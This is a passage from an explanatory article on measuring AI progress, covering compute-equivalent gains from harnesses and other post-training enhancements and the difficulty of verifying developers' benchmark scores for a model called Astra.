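*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced GSM8K, describes an experiment in which a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each problem and a second model was trained to choose the best one. This did slightly better than a fine-tuned GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters that answered once. Both GPT-3 models had pretrained on about the same amount of text, and training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the gain was equivalent to using about 29 times (175/6) as much pretraining compute.

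Davidson and colleagues applied the idea to published work on tool use, prompting, harnesses, selection among solutions and generated training data. They called all of these "post-training enhancements", a broader category than post-training that changes the weights. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase in pretraining compute, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

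The estimates rely entirely on models that other researchers had already compared, and those models may have differed in more than compute. Researchers also tend to publish enhancements that worked, on the tasks where they worked best. The measure counts only pretraining compute, so it leaves out the compute used to generate 100 solutions per problem in the GSM8K example.

A large CEG can also mean that extra pretraining does little for a task. Suppose scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, by b points for every tenfold increase. An enhancement that adds Δ points then has

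CEG = 10^(Δ/b)

An enhancement that adds 10 points is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 3.2 if b is 20, and by 100 if b is 5. A web browser has no finite CEG for a task that no amount of text prediction would solve, such as reading today's news.

Nobody outside OpenAI can do the calculation for Astra's adapter, because it requires a series of OpenAI models that differ only in pretraining compute and their scores in the standard harness. OpenAI publishes neither the series nor the scores. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used data from HAL, which include the same models in different harnesses, to estimate more directly how much harnesses matter. They conclude that in some cases it makes nearly as much sense to ask which harness someone is running as which model.

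### Training data, revisions and budgets

The system card, the technical report a developer publishes with a new model, may not supply the missing details. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford looked in Astra's card for the method behind an internal hallucination test. According to The Next Web, they found "barely any details about the evaluation" and not even the number of test items. Without this information, a reader can't work out the margin of error, let alone tell which part of the system produced an improvement.

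Published figures can also change. Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that five metrics had changed. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. Some changes favoured Anthropic's models. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, while checkpoints, harnesses and grading are still changing. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the checkpoint, the harness and the run.

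That much variation is enough for choosing the best run to inflate a score. If repeated runs scatter around the true score with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of six will be about 2.5 points too high on average. The draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which matches the adapter result at maximum effort. The launch post used the best result from the six effort levels. The choice made little difference here, but on a benchmark with noisier scores, readers would need to know how many runs the developer chose from.

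Independent testing removes some of this freedom. ARC Prize publishes its test code and replays of each game, reports one run instead of the best of several, and says donations from AI developers don't influence its tests. Its policy caps spending at $10,000 per run, but all twelve of Astra's listed runs cost more. If the cap stopped other models from finishing, their scores aren't comparable with Astra's.

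Outside testers cannot check what a model was trained on. ARC Prize asks developers not to retain the semi-private games, but accepts that some may leak over time. It checks for leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private games. This comparison would not detect a developer training on thousands of similar games of its own, because that would raise both scores. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this, but outsiders could not tell from the scores whether such training explains part of the rise from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%.

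The line between model and harness also moves over time. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that researchers first added step-by-step prompting to GPT-3 from the outside, before OpenAI developed the idea internally and sold it as the reasoning model o1. ARC Prize expects other good harness ideas to be built into models in the same way. Its standard harness keeps constant only the software on ARC Prize's side of the connection, and outsiders can't see what runs on the developer's servers. If a later model summarises its own history on those servers, its score will go up, and outsiders won't be able to tell whether the improvement came from better weights.
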